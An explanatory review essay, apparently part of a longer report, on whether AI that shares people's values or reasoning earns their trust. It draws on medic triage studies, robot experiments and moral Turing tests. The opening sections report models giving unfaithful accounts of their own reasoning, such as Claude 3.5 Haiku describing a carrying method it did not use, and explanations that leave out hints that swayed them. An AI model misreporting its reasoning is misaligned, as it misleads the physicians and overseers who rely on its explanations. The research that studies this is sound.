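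A language model can give a false account of how it did even simple arithmetic. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Anyone comparing that explanation with their own method would have wrongly thought the model added as they do.

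Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account, since any readable explanation has to compress a huge calculation. In their tests on three small models, many explanations that did not mention a hint still passed other tests of faithfulness, such as whether the answer changed when they deleted the written reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

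They are right that one omission doesn't make a whole explanation worthless. But omissions matter a great deal to a physician judging whether a model reasons as she does. If the model counts criminal records but mentions only dependents and waiting time, its explanation could be true and still wrongly persuade her that it does. An explanation that appears in one of 16 attempts is also little use to someone who reads only one attempt.

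The evidence on moral choices is more encouraging. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested models on choices such as whether to save five rich people or four poor people. When the prompt contained information meant to sway the choice, the models usually wrote in their reasoning that it had shaped their decision. Faithfulness therefore seems to depend on the kind of influence, and models may report the influence of an argument more readily than that of an answer's position on the page.

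Madur's results suggest a looser link between reasons and verdicts. Turning on step-by-step reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict in 1% of scenarios, but changed the ethical theory it named as its basis in 9%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6% and 11%. Some of this difference is expected, since the models chose from six theories but only two verdicts, and the named theory also varied more when Madur repeated a question. Still, a physician told that the system "reasons as a utilitarian" shouldn't infer much from the label.

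Little has been published on whether the newest models explain themselves truthfully. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, using different methods, while Google DeepMind covers the subject in separate research but not systematically in its safety reports. Meanwhile, many researchers treat written reasoning as an accurate account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues found this in about 22% of the 1,000 papers on chain of thought they analysed, and in 40% of the medical papers among them.

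### Why written principles don't settle the matter

Some developers train models on explicit principles, but this does not guarantee that the models decide for the right reasons. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and further training favours answers that fit the list better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the principles shape the model only indirectly. Nobody can reliably verify that a principle caused a particular decision, or that the model will keep following it in unfamiliar cases.

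Suppose, for example, the principle is that patients who have waited longest deserve priority. If most long-waiting patients in the training cases are also old, a model could earn nearly the same rewards by favouring old patients. It could also learn to cite the principle, because answers that cite it look better. Its verdicts and reasons would both appear to follow the principle until it had to judge the case of a young patient who had waited ten years.

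A developer could test for this by varying age and waiting time separately, or by looking inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers can identify broad moral categories in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes about itself. But finding that a model represents fairness internally doesn't show that fairness determined who got the kidney.

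### Small models that people can read

For a narrow task such as ranking patients, a hospital may not need a language model to make the decision. Dickerson and colleagues trained several models on 132 people's choices between patients described by age, drinking and dependents, using 30 choices from each person for training and another ten for testing. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, predicted 77.6% of the choices correctly. The best fine-tuned language model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 76.7%, up from 58.0% before fine-tuning. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the tree predicted 64.4% and the language model 65.8%.

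The tree's explanation is the list of questions that led to its answer, so it is faithful by construction. A physician can follow each step and change the patient's age to see whether the answer changes as it should. She will also find out if the tree uses something she thinks is irrelevant.

But the physician may well find the process foreign, because the tree was trained on the pooled choices of 132 people and doesn't necessarily describe how any one of them thinks. A model fitted to her own choices could come closer to describing her thinking, though such models have limits.

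A small model also needs someone to reduce each patient to a few numbers. A hospital could have a language model read the doctors' letters and fill in the numbers, then leave the choice to the decision tree. The physician would get a truthful account of why a heavy drinker ranked below a light one, but perhaps not of why the language model had classified this patient as a heavy drinker.

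## Experiments on whether similarity raises trust

People tend to trust an AI more when its decisions reflect their own priorities. But in the most direct test, the effect was small among military medics, and in a study of students, a robot that adapted to their values gained no extra trust if its values were already close to theirs. In most of these experiments, people also agreed with more of the verdicts of the more similar AI, so it is hard to tell whether its reasoning mattered. Researchers who varied reasons and verdicts separately in 2026 found no clear evidence that shared reasons raise trust beyond the effect of a shared verdict.

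### Matching an AI to a medic's priorities

The most direct test comes from In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2022) announced it as an attempt to build trusted AI for decisions with no agreed right answer. The programme therefore scores an AI by how closely it matches a trusted person. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, by the programme's manager, Turek (2024), presents this score as a way to establish appropriate trust.

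The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four priorities on which medics differ:

- **Merit focus:** how far they rank patients by the patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far they favour patients connected to their own unit.
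- **Personal safety:** how far they protect themselves when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far they look for more casualties instead of treating the ones they have.

The researchers use a set of dilemmas to measure a medic's priorities, and developers then set an AI to match or oppose those priorities. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one developer's method. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects a priority, and the system uses simple arithmetic to pick the option whose rating is closest to the target.

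Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medic scores 0.7 out of 1 on affiliation focus. The language model rates treating a soldier from the medic's unit at 0.9 and treating an equally injured stranger at 0.2. The AI treats the soldier, because 0.9 is closer to the medic's score than 0.2 is (a distance of 0.2 rather than 0.5). For a medic who scores 0.4, it would treat the stranger. The AI matches the medic's priorities, and often the medic's decisions, but it uses a different process, since medics presumably don't decide by measuring distances between scores.

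McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant saw decisions by an AI adjusted to be close to their own priorities, one adjusted to be far from them, and an unadjusted baseline, and rated their trust in each. The researchers calculated alignment by comparing the participant's answers to the dilemmas with the AI's decisions.

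Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of .22 when the AI was matched on a single priority and .23 when it was matched on several. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but a correlation of .22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22 squared). If both measures followed bell curves, a medic who saw an AI with above-average alignment would have about a 57% chance of giving it above-average trust, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference.

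Even this may overstate how much alignment would matter in ordinary use. The researchers picked the most and least similar targets available for each medic, and comparing extremes usually makes a correlation larger. A hospital or army choosing between two commercial systems would probably see smaller differences in alignment.

### Why most medics' choices went to the aligned AI

The results for delegation look much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, the group McVay and colleagues call "delegators" chose the aligned AI 85% of the time. Each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

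This is compatible with the small correlation for trust, because a medic who trusts one AI only slightly more than another can still choose it every time. The medics also rated their trust in each AI separately but chose between two of them directly, and direct comparisons can make a difference more noticeable. Similarly, Bigman and Gray found that their medical computer's better success rate swayed people only when they could compare it with a doctor's.

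The 85% also depends on who counts as a delegator, which presumably means any participant willing to hand over the decision at all. McVay and colleagues don't say how many delegators there were. If half of the medics had refused to delegate to any AI, the 85% would describe only the other half. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to raise the preference for aligned AI over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. Because the result matches this target exactly, it is especially important to know who was excluded.

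Two other publications from 2025 report similar work. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025), an engineering conference paper, describes an early validation of the approach. A journal article on medical triage states its main result in its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

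### What the medics knew about the decider

British military medics took part in a related trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, says the trial used DARPA's methods. The trial covered merit and affiliation focus, and how much weight medics gave to the length and quality of a patient's future life. One question was whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or an injured victim first.

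The researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the responses of a lead "medic" whose priorities either matched or opposed their own, and decided whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate to them. The researchers told participants only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without giving results, and said the analysis would inform further research.

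If participants had known they were judging an AI, their general views about machines might have obscured the effect of similar priorities. But because they thought they were judging a colleague, the results can only show that similarity raises trust in a colleague. They might react differently to the same decisions from a machine, especially if, like some of the kidney interviewees, they think a machine lacks empathy.

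McVay and colleagues don't say whether the American participants knew that both deciders were machines. The British trial borrowed the American methods, so the Americans may not have known either. If so, the 85% shows only which decider medics prefer without that knowledge, so it can't show that a like-minded AI overcomes people's wariness of AI.

### A robot that learned its users' values

An earlier pair of experiments suggests that adapting an AI to its user helps only if the AI starts out with the wrong values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) had 54 students at the University of Michigan play a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 buildings, a robot recommended going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured vehicle. Going straight in saved time, but a soldier who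 met a gunman without protection lost health.

People differed in how they weighed health against time, and the robot had its own weighting. Each student completed three missions. In one, the robot used its own fixed values and assumed that the student shared them. In another, it estimated the student's values from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own. In the third, it adopted the values it had learned from the student. The students rated their trust in the robot after every building.

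In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot started with a good estimate of what people like them usually valued. In the second, with 24 others, it started with no such information.

| What the robot knew at first | What it did | Average trust, from 0 to 1 | Recommendations followed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values | Kept its own values | 0.73 | 36.0 |
| Typical values | Learned the student's values but kept its own | 0.71 | 35.3 |
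| Typical values | Adopted the student's values | 0.72 | 36.0 |
| Nothing | Kept its own values | 0.42 | 28.2 |
| Nothing | Learned the student's values but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 |
| Nothing | Adopted the student's values | 0.65 | 35.6 |

In the second experiment, adopting the student's values raised trust by about half. In the first it made no difference, presumably because the robot's values were already close to most students'. Students in the first experiment were actually less willing to rely on the adapting robot in future than on the fixed one (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that changing its behaviour made the robot harder to predict.

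For a kidney system, this could mean that a model of typical judgements would earn as much trust as one fitted to each physician. But the students were all from one university and disagreed only about how to trade health against time. Physicians differ in more ways, so an average model would probably suit fewer of them.

The large gain in trust is hard to interpret because, as the table shows, students also followed seven more recommendations out of 40 when the robot adopted their values. They may have trusted the robot because it shared their values, or just because they liked being told to do what they already wanted to do. Trust could also have made them follow more recommendations. Better results are unlikely to explain the gain, since mission scores did not differ significantly between robots in either experiment.

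### When different values lead to the same advice

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 24 students' results alongside a computer simulation. Because of the costs used in the simulation, a mismatch in values seriously damaged trust only when the town was dangerous.

Let w be the weight someone gives to health, from 0 to 1, so that the weight on time is 1 − w. If p is the chance that a building contains a gunman, the two options have these expected costs:

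- going straight in: 10 × w × p
- waiting for the armoured vehicle: 10 × (1 − w)

A person with a health weight of 0.7 should wait if 0.7p is greater than 0.3, where p is the chance of a gunman, so they should wait if that chance is above about 43%. A robot with a health weight of 0.5 would wait only if 0.5p were greater than 0.5, which is impossible, so under these assumptions it always recommends going in. If the chance of a gunman is 20%, the person and the robot agree on going in despite their different values. If it is 90%, the person wants protection and the robot advises against it.

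(The simulated robot also considered how its advice would affect the person's future trust, which complicates the calculation but not the basic point.)

People can therefore work with an AI for a long time without discovering that its values differ from theirs. If most pairs of patients were easy to rank, a physician might likewise come to trust a kidney system on the easy cases and find out what it values only when a hard one arrived.

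The simulation can't show that real people respond to shared values, because the researchers programmed the simulated people to trust the robot more whenever its advice turned out at least as well, by their own values, as the alternative would have. Even so, shared values did not always produce trust. When the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, the robot kept recommending protection against gunmen, though there usually weren't any. The simulated person judged the robot by the results and lost trust in it because so much time had been wasted.

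### Machines that make human mistakes

People may also prefer a machine that makes mistakes on the same questions they would. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested this with questions that have right answers. Its 596 American participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again.

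The researchers built machine advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One kind was wrong on questions that most people got wrong, another on questions that most people got right, and a third at random. Participants answered 25 questions with feedback, which let them learn how their adviser behaved, and then another 25 for small cash rewards. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the machine's advice and could then change their answer.

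When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 43% of the time if the machine made human-like mistakes and 26% of the time if it made the opposite kind. They also considered the human-like machine more useful and predictable, and about six percentage points more accurate, although it was no more accurate. However, they rated the human-like machine significantly higher than the one that made random mistakes only for predictability. Much of the effect on ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of absurd mistakes.

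The gap between 43% and 26% doesn't measure only confidence in the machine, either, because the two machines contradicted people on different questions. A machine that fails on easy questions will often contradict someone who is sure of the answer, for example by classifying an obviously elderly man as under 21. The researchers estimate that when advice contradicted people and was wrong, they accepted it about 34% of the time from the human-like machine and 12% of the time from its opposite. When the advice was correct, the figures were about 47% and 36%. Similarity made a bigger difference when the machine was wrong, as we would expect if the human-like machine's mistakes were harder to spot.

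The less human-like machine still changed more answers overall, because it disagreed with people more often. A system that makes the same mistakes as physicians may therefore be more persuasive when it disagrees with them, but it will have fewer chances to correct those mistakes.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured participants' reliance on the machine and opinions of it, but not their trust in it. They matched the machine's mistakes to those of people in general rather than to each participant's own. They varied only the machine's answers, and participants did not learn how it had reached them.

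### Similarity that people do not notice

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary value similarity directly and found that an AI can share someone's values without the person noticing. Their 89 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. The researchers created five AI agents for each person. The first promoted the two values the person ranked highest, the second promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the lowest.

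Participants then imagined rescuing a hostage, with advice from each agent. All five recommended protective gear but added different remarks. For example, an agent promoting security and self-direction said to hand the kidnapper over to the police but let the participant choose the equipment.

Participants should have rated the first agent as most similar to themselves, but they rated the second higher. The researchers therefore dropped the five categories and compared each participant's ratings of similarity with their ratings of trust. Perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust, and more than 72% of participants chose the agent they had rated highest on both similarity and trust.

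That is about six times the share that alignment accounted for among the medics. One likely reason is that the medics' alignment was calculated from decisions, whereas these participants rated both similarity and trust themselves within a few minutes. Someone who liked an agent for any reason could easily have rated it highly on both.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how warm, competent and empathetic a language model seemed. All three traits made people see the model as more similar to themselves, up to a point, and competence also steadily raised trust. A chatbot that merely seems competent could therefore score highly for both similarity and trust without sharing any of the user's values.

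Telling people about an AI's values may not make them trust it more. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI writing assistant 20.1% less, on average, when they saw a description of its values. Reliance fell most when the description did not compare the AI's values with the user's. Perhaps the description reminded people that the assistant might be pushing a point of view. The result may not apply to decisions like kidney allocation, and relying less on a writing assistant may be sensible. But the claim about cognitive alignment requires an AI to show people how it decides, and in this study describing the AI's values made people rely on it less.

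### Shared reasons compared with shared verdicts

None of these experiments separates an AI's reasons from its conclusions well enough to show which matters to people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to do this. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a values questionnaire similar to the one in the hostage experiment and then read eight everyday dilemmas.

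In one dilemma, the narrator's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the narrator is exhausted and has a big presentation on Monday. For a participant who put caring for friends above personal success, the three AI advisers said roughly this:

- **Shared verdict and reasons:** Go to the party, because Maya needs a friend beside her.
- **Shared verdict only:** Go to the party, because handling both commitments will build a reputation for reliability.
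- **Shared reasons only:** Stay at home, because a worn-out guest can't give Maya real warmth.

Each adviser kept to its pattern across all eight dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would ask if they faced a similar decision. Later they considered new tasks, such as apologising to a friend or screening job applicants, and chose which adviser, if any, they would consult or allow to act for them. They also chose whether to let one draft a message to a friend. They did not see what the advisers would say about the new tasks.

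People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their verdict, which received 40% of the choices. The adviser that shared both received 31%, and the one that shared only their verdict received 29%. The table compares the advisers in pairs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference when choosing whom to ask, in percentage points | Difference for new tasks |
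|---|---|---|---|
| Both shared, against verdict only | Reasons | +1.9 (−3.7 to +7.2) | +4.9 (−4.2 to +13.9) |
| Both shared, against reasons only | Verdict | −8.3 (−13.7 to −2.7) | +6.0 (−2.6 to +14.6) |
| Reasons only, against verdict only | Both | +10.1 (+3.9 to +16.2) | −1.1 (−9.7 to +7.4) |

The first row best tests whether shared reasons add anything to a shared verdict. They added 1.9 percentage points, which is easily explained by chance. The overall preference for the reasons-only adviser does not show that shared reasons helped. Its advantage over the adviser that shared both reasons and verdict must come from its different verdict, since both appealed to the participant's values.

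Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative to their own view, argued from values they accept. Another possibility is that some participants enjoyed being told that a self-serving choice, such as skipping the party, was the caring one. Of the 121 participants, 107 put the welfare of others above their own success or power, so in half of the dilemmas the reasons-only adviser told most people to do the more self-serving thing for a kind reason. The preference for this adviser seemed stronger in those dilemmas.

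Wanting to ask an adviser is also different from trusting it. A manager might consult a colleague who always argues the other side but never leave that colleague in charge. On the new tasks, the reasons-only adviser lost its advantage, and participants had no clear favourite among the three. Many participants wanted no AI at all. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about letting one act.

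The refusal rate for drafting was 41% among the third of participants with the clearest preferences between competing values, compared with 16% among the third with the weakest. This result was exploratory, but it is some evidence against the idea that like-minded AI will win over the people who care most about having their values respected.

### How much the lack of a difference means

The result in the first row calls for caution, partly because the reasons given in the replies may not have differed enough for people to notice. When other readers compared two replies that recommended the same thing, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average. Most could identify the value behind a single reply, but two arguments for going to the same party apparently sounded similar.

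The researchers also did not ask participants what they would do themselves. They inferred each person's verdict from the values questionnaire, but someone who cares more about friendship than success might still stay at home before an important presentation. For that person, the adviser labelled as sharing only their reasons would have shared their verdict too.

Participants' explanations suggest that the labels did not always match what people perceived. Of 95 people who explained their overall favourite, 31 said it fitted their own thinking, values or choices. Of these, twelve had picked the adviser that shared only their verdict, ten the one that shared only their reasons, and nine the one that shared both, which was designed to be the most similar. The numbers are too small to draw conclusions from the order.

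Even a perfect version of this experiment would test similarity of stated values, not process similarity. A language model wrote each reply to defend a given verdict by appealing to a given value. The replies didn't describe how an adviser had weighed friendship against success, or what would have changed its verdict. Replies like these could not express the physician's rule about dependents and waiting time.

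### An experiment that could isolate reasoning

Researchers find it hard to isolate process similarity because an AI that reasons as someone does will usually agree with them more often. In the medics' study, researchers calculated alignment from decisions. In the Michigan robot study, shared values appeared as recommendations that people welcomed. Agreement can also affect how people read an explanation. Park and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people who agreed with an AI's judgement examined its reasoning less closely. People who like a verdict may therefore assume that the AI reasoned as they did.

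Researchers could not fully solve this by recording how often people agree with the AI and adjusting for it afterwards. If agreement and similar reasoning nearly always occur together, researchers have few cases from which to estimate their separate effects. And if they measure agreement after people have seen the advice, as with the robot, some of the agreement they adjust for may be a result of trust.

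A better approach uses two AIs that reach the same verdicts by different methods, such as the ordered rule and the matching points model from the earlier worked example. The rule counts dependents only if the gap in years of life is less than five, while the model always adds one point per year and 4.5 points for any dependents.

Researchers could recruit people who follow the rule, checking both their choices and their own accounts of how they chose. Suppose a participant chooses a patient who would gain 15 years and has no dependents over a second patient who would gain 8 years and has one child. The researchers could make the AI disagree without changing its reasoning by giving it a different medical forecast, in which the second patient would gain 12 years. Both the rule and the scoring model would then choose the second patient.

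| | Same forecast as the participant | Different forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **AI uses the participant's rule** | First patient, because a gap of seven years settles it | Second patient, because a gap of three years is too small and only this patient has a dependent |
| **AI adds up points** | First patient, by 15 points to 12.5 | Second patient, by 16.5 points to 15 |

Within each column, only the process differs, while the facts and the verdict stay the same. If participants trusted the rule-following AI more in the first column, shared reasoning would have raised trust beyond the effect of a shared verdict. The second column would test whether shared reasoning makes a disagreement easier to accept. That might matter more in practice, because a physician most needs trust when an AI recommends something she wouldn't have chosen.

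The explanations would have to be truthful, equally long and equally clear. Participants should also predict each AI's verdicts in new cases, since they might trust the rule-following AI only because it was easier to predict. The researchers would need to ask them how similar each AI's reasoning seemed, because participants in the hostage experiment failed to notice the intended similarity. Some participants should also have a real decision that they can either delegate or make themselves, perhaps about which of two patients' charities receives a donation.

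If similar reasoning had half as much effect as alignment had on the medics, an experiment in which each participant saw only one AI would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

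## What changes when people know the judge is a machine

The British military medics who judged a lead medic's priorities learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. A hospital can't honestly hide its kidney system, so similarity has to build trust among people who know they are dealing with a machine. It probably can, because the students in the Michigan experiments knew their adviser was a robot, and some of them still trusted it more when it adopted their values. But people trust a machine less than a person who gives the same moral advice, and when they agree with the machine, they are less likely to expect the agreement to last. They may also want a machine to follow different moral rules from a person, in which case a faithful copy of human judgement would be the wrong system to build.

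### Moral Turing tests

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues later suggested a moral Turing test, in which the judges compare only moral statements. A computer could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judges say which answers are more moral. The computer passes that version if it does at least as well as the person.

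In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions with GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They kept the best student answer for each act and paired it with the first answer GPT-4 gave. They then recruited 299 US adults and analysed responses from 286.

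At first, the participants did not know that a computer had written any of the answers. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, virtuous and trustworthy than the students', and agreed with them more. The preference was moderate. Out of ten pairs, the average participant favoured GPT-4 over the student in about one and a half more pairs than the reverse on trustworthiness and about three more on intelligence, with no difference on compassion. Only seven participants guessed without prompting that a machine was involved.

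The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were right between 58% and 82% of the time, depending on the act. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one. Most participants said word choice and length had helped them, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer.

This is an old result about an old model, and the human answers came from students in an introductory course. Participants also did not rate the answers again once they knew the source, and that second rating would matter most here. Near the end of the survey, though, their average willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though they had just found an AI's moral reasoning more trustworthy than a student's.

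A moral Turing test examines only text, as do the benchmarks that score written reasoning. A model that passed might still weigh dependents and waiting time differently from the physician.

### When people have to guess the source

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how people's agreement with a moral judgement relates to whether they think a person or an AI wrote it. Thirty people and two language models answered 60 dilemmas with a yes or no and a short reason. Another 230 participants read these answers. For each one, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reason. They received a small payment for each correct guess. Although the study appeared in August 2026, it used models from the GPT-3.5 family, which are much older than the ones behind today's chatbots.

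Participants did better than chance, guessing correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% of the time with the newer model. The newer model may have been easier to spot because it was pedantic and tended to repeat the wording of the question, for instance by opening with a statement that the act was or was not "appropriate".

Participants did not prefer human answers overall. They agreed more with people on questions with no moral stakes, but more with the AI on the most wrenching dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. The AI's advantage on those dilemmas was statistically clear only for the newer model.

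The pattern changed when the researchers sorted the answers by who participants thought had written them. People agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, whether or not an AI had written them. This held for all three kinds of scenario when the researchers combined the two models' results, but not for the newer model's answers to the most wrenching dilemmas. Participants could therefore prefer an AI's answer while believing a human had written it.

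Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group, in this case humans. That may be right, but participants formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, so the disagreement could have come first. Suppose someone dislikes adding up lives and also expects machines to reason that way. This person will disagree with an answer that adds up lives and guess that a machine wrote it, even if they would have disagreed just as much with a human. The study contains some evidence for this explanation, since words such as "lives" and "save" were associated with disagreement, and in one set of answers similar words were also associated with guesses that the author was an AI.

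That set came from an attempt to disguise the older model, GPT-3.5, by having it shorten its answers and add typing errors. Participants then identified the source correctly less than 60% of the time, but they still agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine. They also kept treating typing errors as a sign of a human author, even though the disguised model now made as many as people did. A few typing errors might be nearly enough to make a kidney system seem human.

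### Advice with and without a label

To test how knowing the source of advice affects people's trust in it, researchers have to assign the source labels themselves. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) did this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters, giving it one of Appiah's replies as a style example. All the letters were published after GPT-4's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in its original training.

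In a pilot study, 187 people judged the advice without knowing who had written it. They included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students, and members of the public. Those who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who saw both side by side chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. This preference came mainly from the public, who chose GPT-4's advice nearly 60% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time and the business students 51.3%, neither clearly different from an even split.

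The main experiment divided 642 people from an online panel into three groups. Everyone considered five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share of choices that favoured the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with true labels | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
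| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without labels | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

The question changed between the 27.4% and 46.8% results, as the middle column shows, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference. So the increase is not clear evidence that people will warm to moral AI once they see what it can do. A person can find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to take their next problem to a human.

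The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so comparing them gives a much clearer measure of the labels' effect. Labels reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points, a real drop but a small one compared with the reluctance in the first group. Most people who preferred the AI's advice without a label would presumably have preferred it with one too.

Participants also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7, and the results suggest that labels raised Appiah's ratings more than they lowered the AI's. Without labels, the AI's advice averaged about 5.05 and Appiah's 4.94. With labels, the AI's average fell to about 4.90, a drop small enough to be due to chance, while Appiah's rose to 5.18. Some of what looks like distrust of AI may therefore be respect for a human expert. In that case, labelling the kidney system as AI would put it at a greater disadvantage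 against a distinguished ethics committee than against an overworked junior doctor.

For four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read both labelled answers favoured the AI less often than people who had read neither. One of the four was about moving beach gear that someone had left unattended. In these cases Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Advice that avoids a verdict isn't much use to someone who has to decide, even if it can be hard to disagree with.

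Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider an AI's arguments before revealing their source, though they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. For the kidney system, the possible gain of about seven percentage points seems too small to justify much secrecy. A physician who always learns the source before she decides may not mind the delay. But if she found out a month later, she could reasonably feel that the hospital had tricked her, and she might trust it less.

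In this experiment, GPT-4 imitated Appiah rather than the participants. The results show how a label affects the way people receive good advice, but not whether they would mind the label less if the AI reasoned as they do.

### Agreeing with a machine

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) comes closer to answering that question because it measured whether people agreed with the advice. It reports four studies with a total of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, each participant read about either human or AI advisers, and both kinds gave identical recommendations.

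In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and a crying baby will give them away unless someone smothers it. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one. Participants first said what they thought should happen, then read an adviser's recommendation. The advice was either utilitarian, favouring the best total outcome, or based on the principle that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

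Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and placed more blame on anyone who followed their advice. Since the AI and human advisers gave identical recommendations, the content of the advice can't explain these differences. Trust ratings for the AI advisers still tended to be above the middle of the scale.

Utilitarian advice also reduced trust in advisers, whether human or AI. In the cellar case, participants trusted an adviser less for recommending the baby's death. In cases like the one with the gas, they trusted the utilitarian adviser more, but because most of them agreed with redirecting the gas. Once Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case.

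The second study added gentler examples, such as whether a parent should donate to a malaria charity that would save many children abroad or help buy a guide dog for a child at their son's school. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but only because they disagreed with the advice. When the advice was to harm someone for the greater good, some distrust remained even after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with it, and this distrust was stronger for human advisers than for AI ones. Participants had expected the AI to be utilitarian, which may be why they held it less against a machine.

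The results on agreement are partly encouraging for anyone who wants to build trust through similarity. People trusted advisers much more when they agreed with the advice, and agreement predicted trust far more strongly than whether the adviser was human. Agreement also seemed to increase trust in AI and human advisers about equally. But among people who agreed with the advice to the same degree, those who thought it came from an AI still trusted the adviser less.

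The researchers also asked whether participants expected the adviser to share their view on a different moral problem. The more people agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again. Agreement with an AI adviser did not raise their expectations in the same way. The effect was small, but it appeared in both studies. Myers and Everett take it to mean that people are more likely to see good moral advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

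This makes it less likely that a kidney system could earn trust just by agreeing with its users. Suppose the physician and a new colleague choose the same patient in a difficult case. She will probably take this as a sign of good judgement and expect them to agree about the next one. If the kidney system chooses the same patient, she may trust it more than if it had disagreed, but treat the match as weaker evidence of what it will choose next time. A record of matching verdicts would then build trust more slowly for the system than for the colleague. However, nobody in these studies saw such a record, and after a hundred matching cases people might find it hard to dismiss the agreement as chance.

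The military cadets in the three-month study show that people can agree with a machine without giving it credit. Tossell and colleagues report that cadets who followed the robot's advice gave their own reasons for the choice, such as the smaller number of deaths. One thought that the robot probably had good information behind its suggestion but did "not completely trust the moral reasoning of the AI system". If people who agree with a machine conclude only that they were right all along, they have no reason to trust it more.

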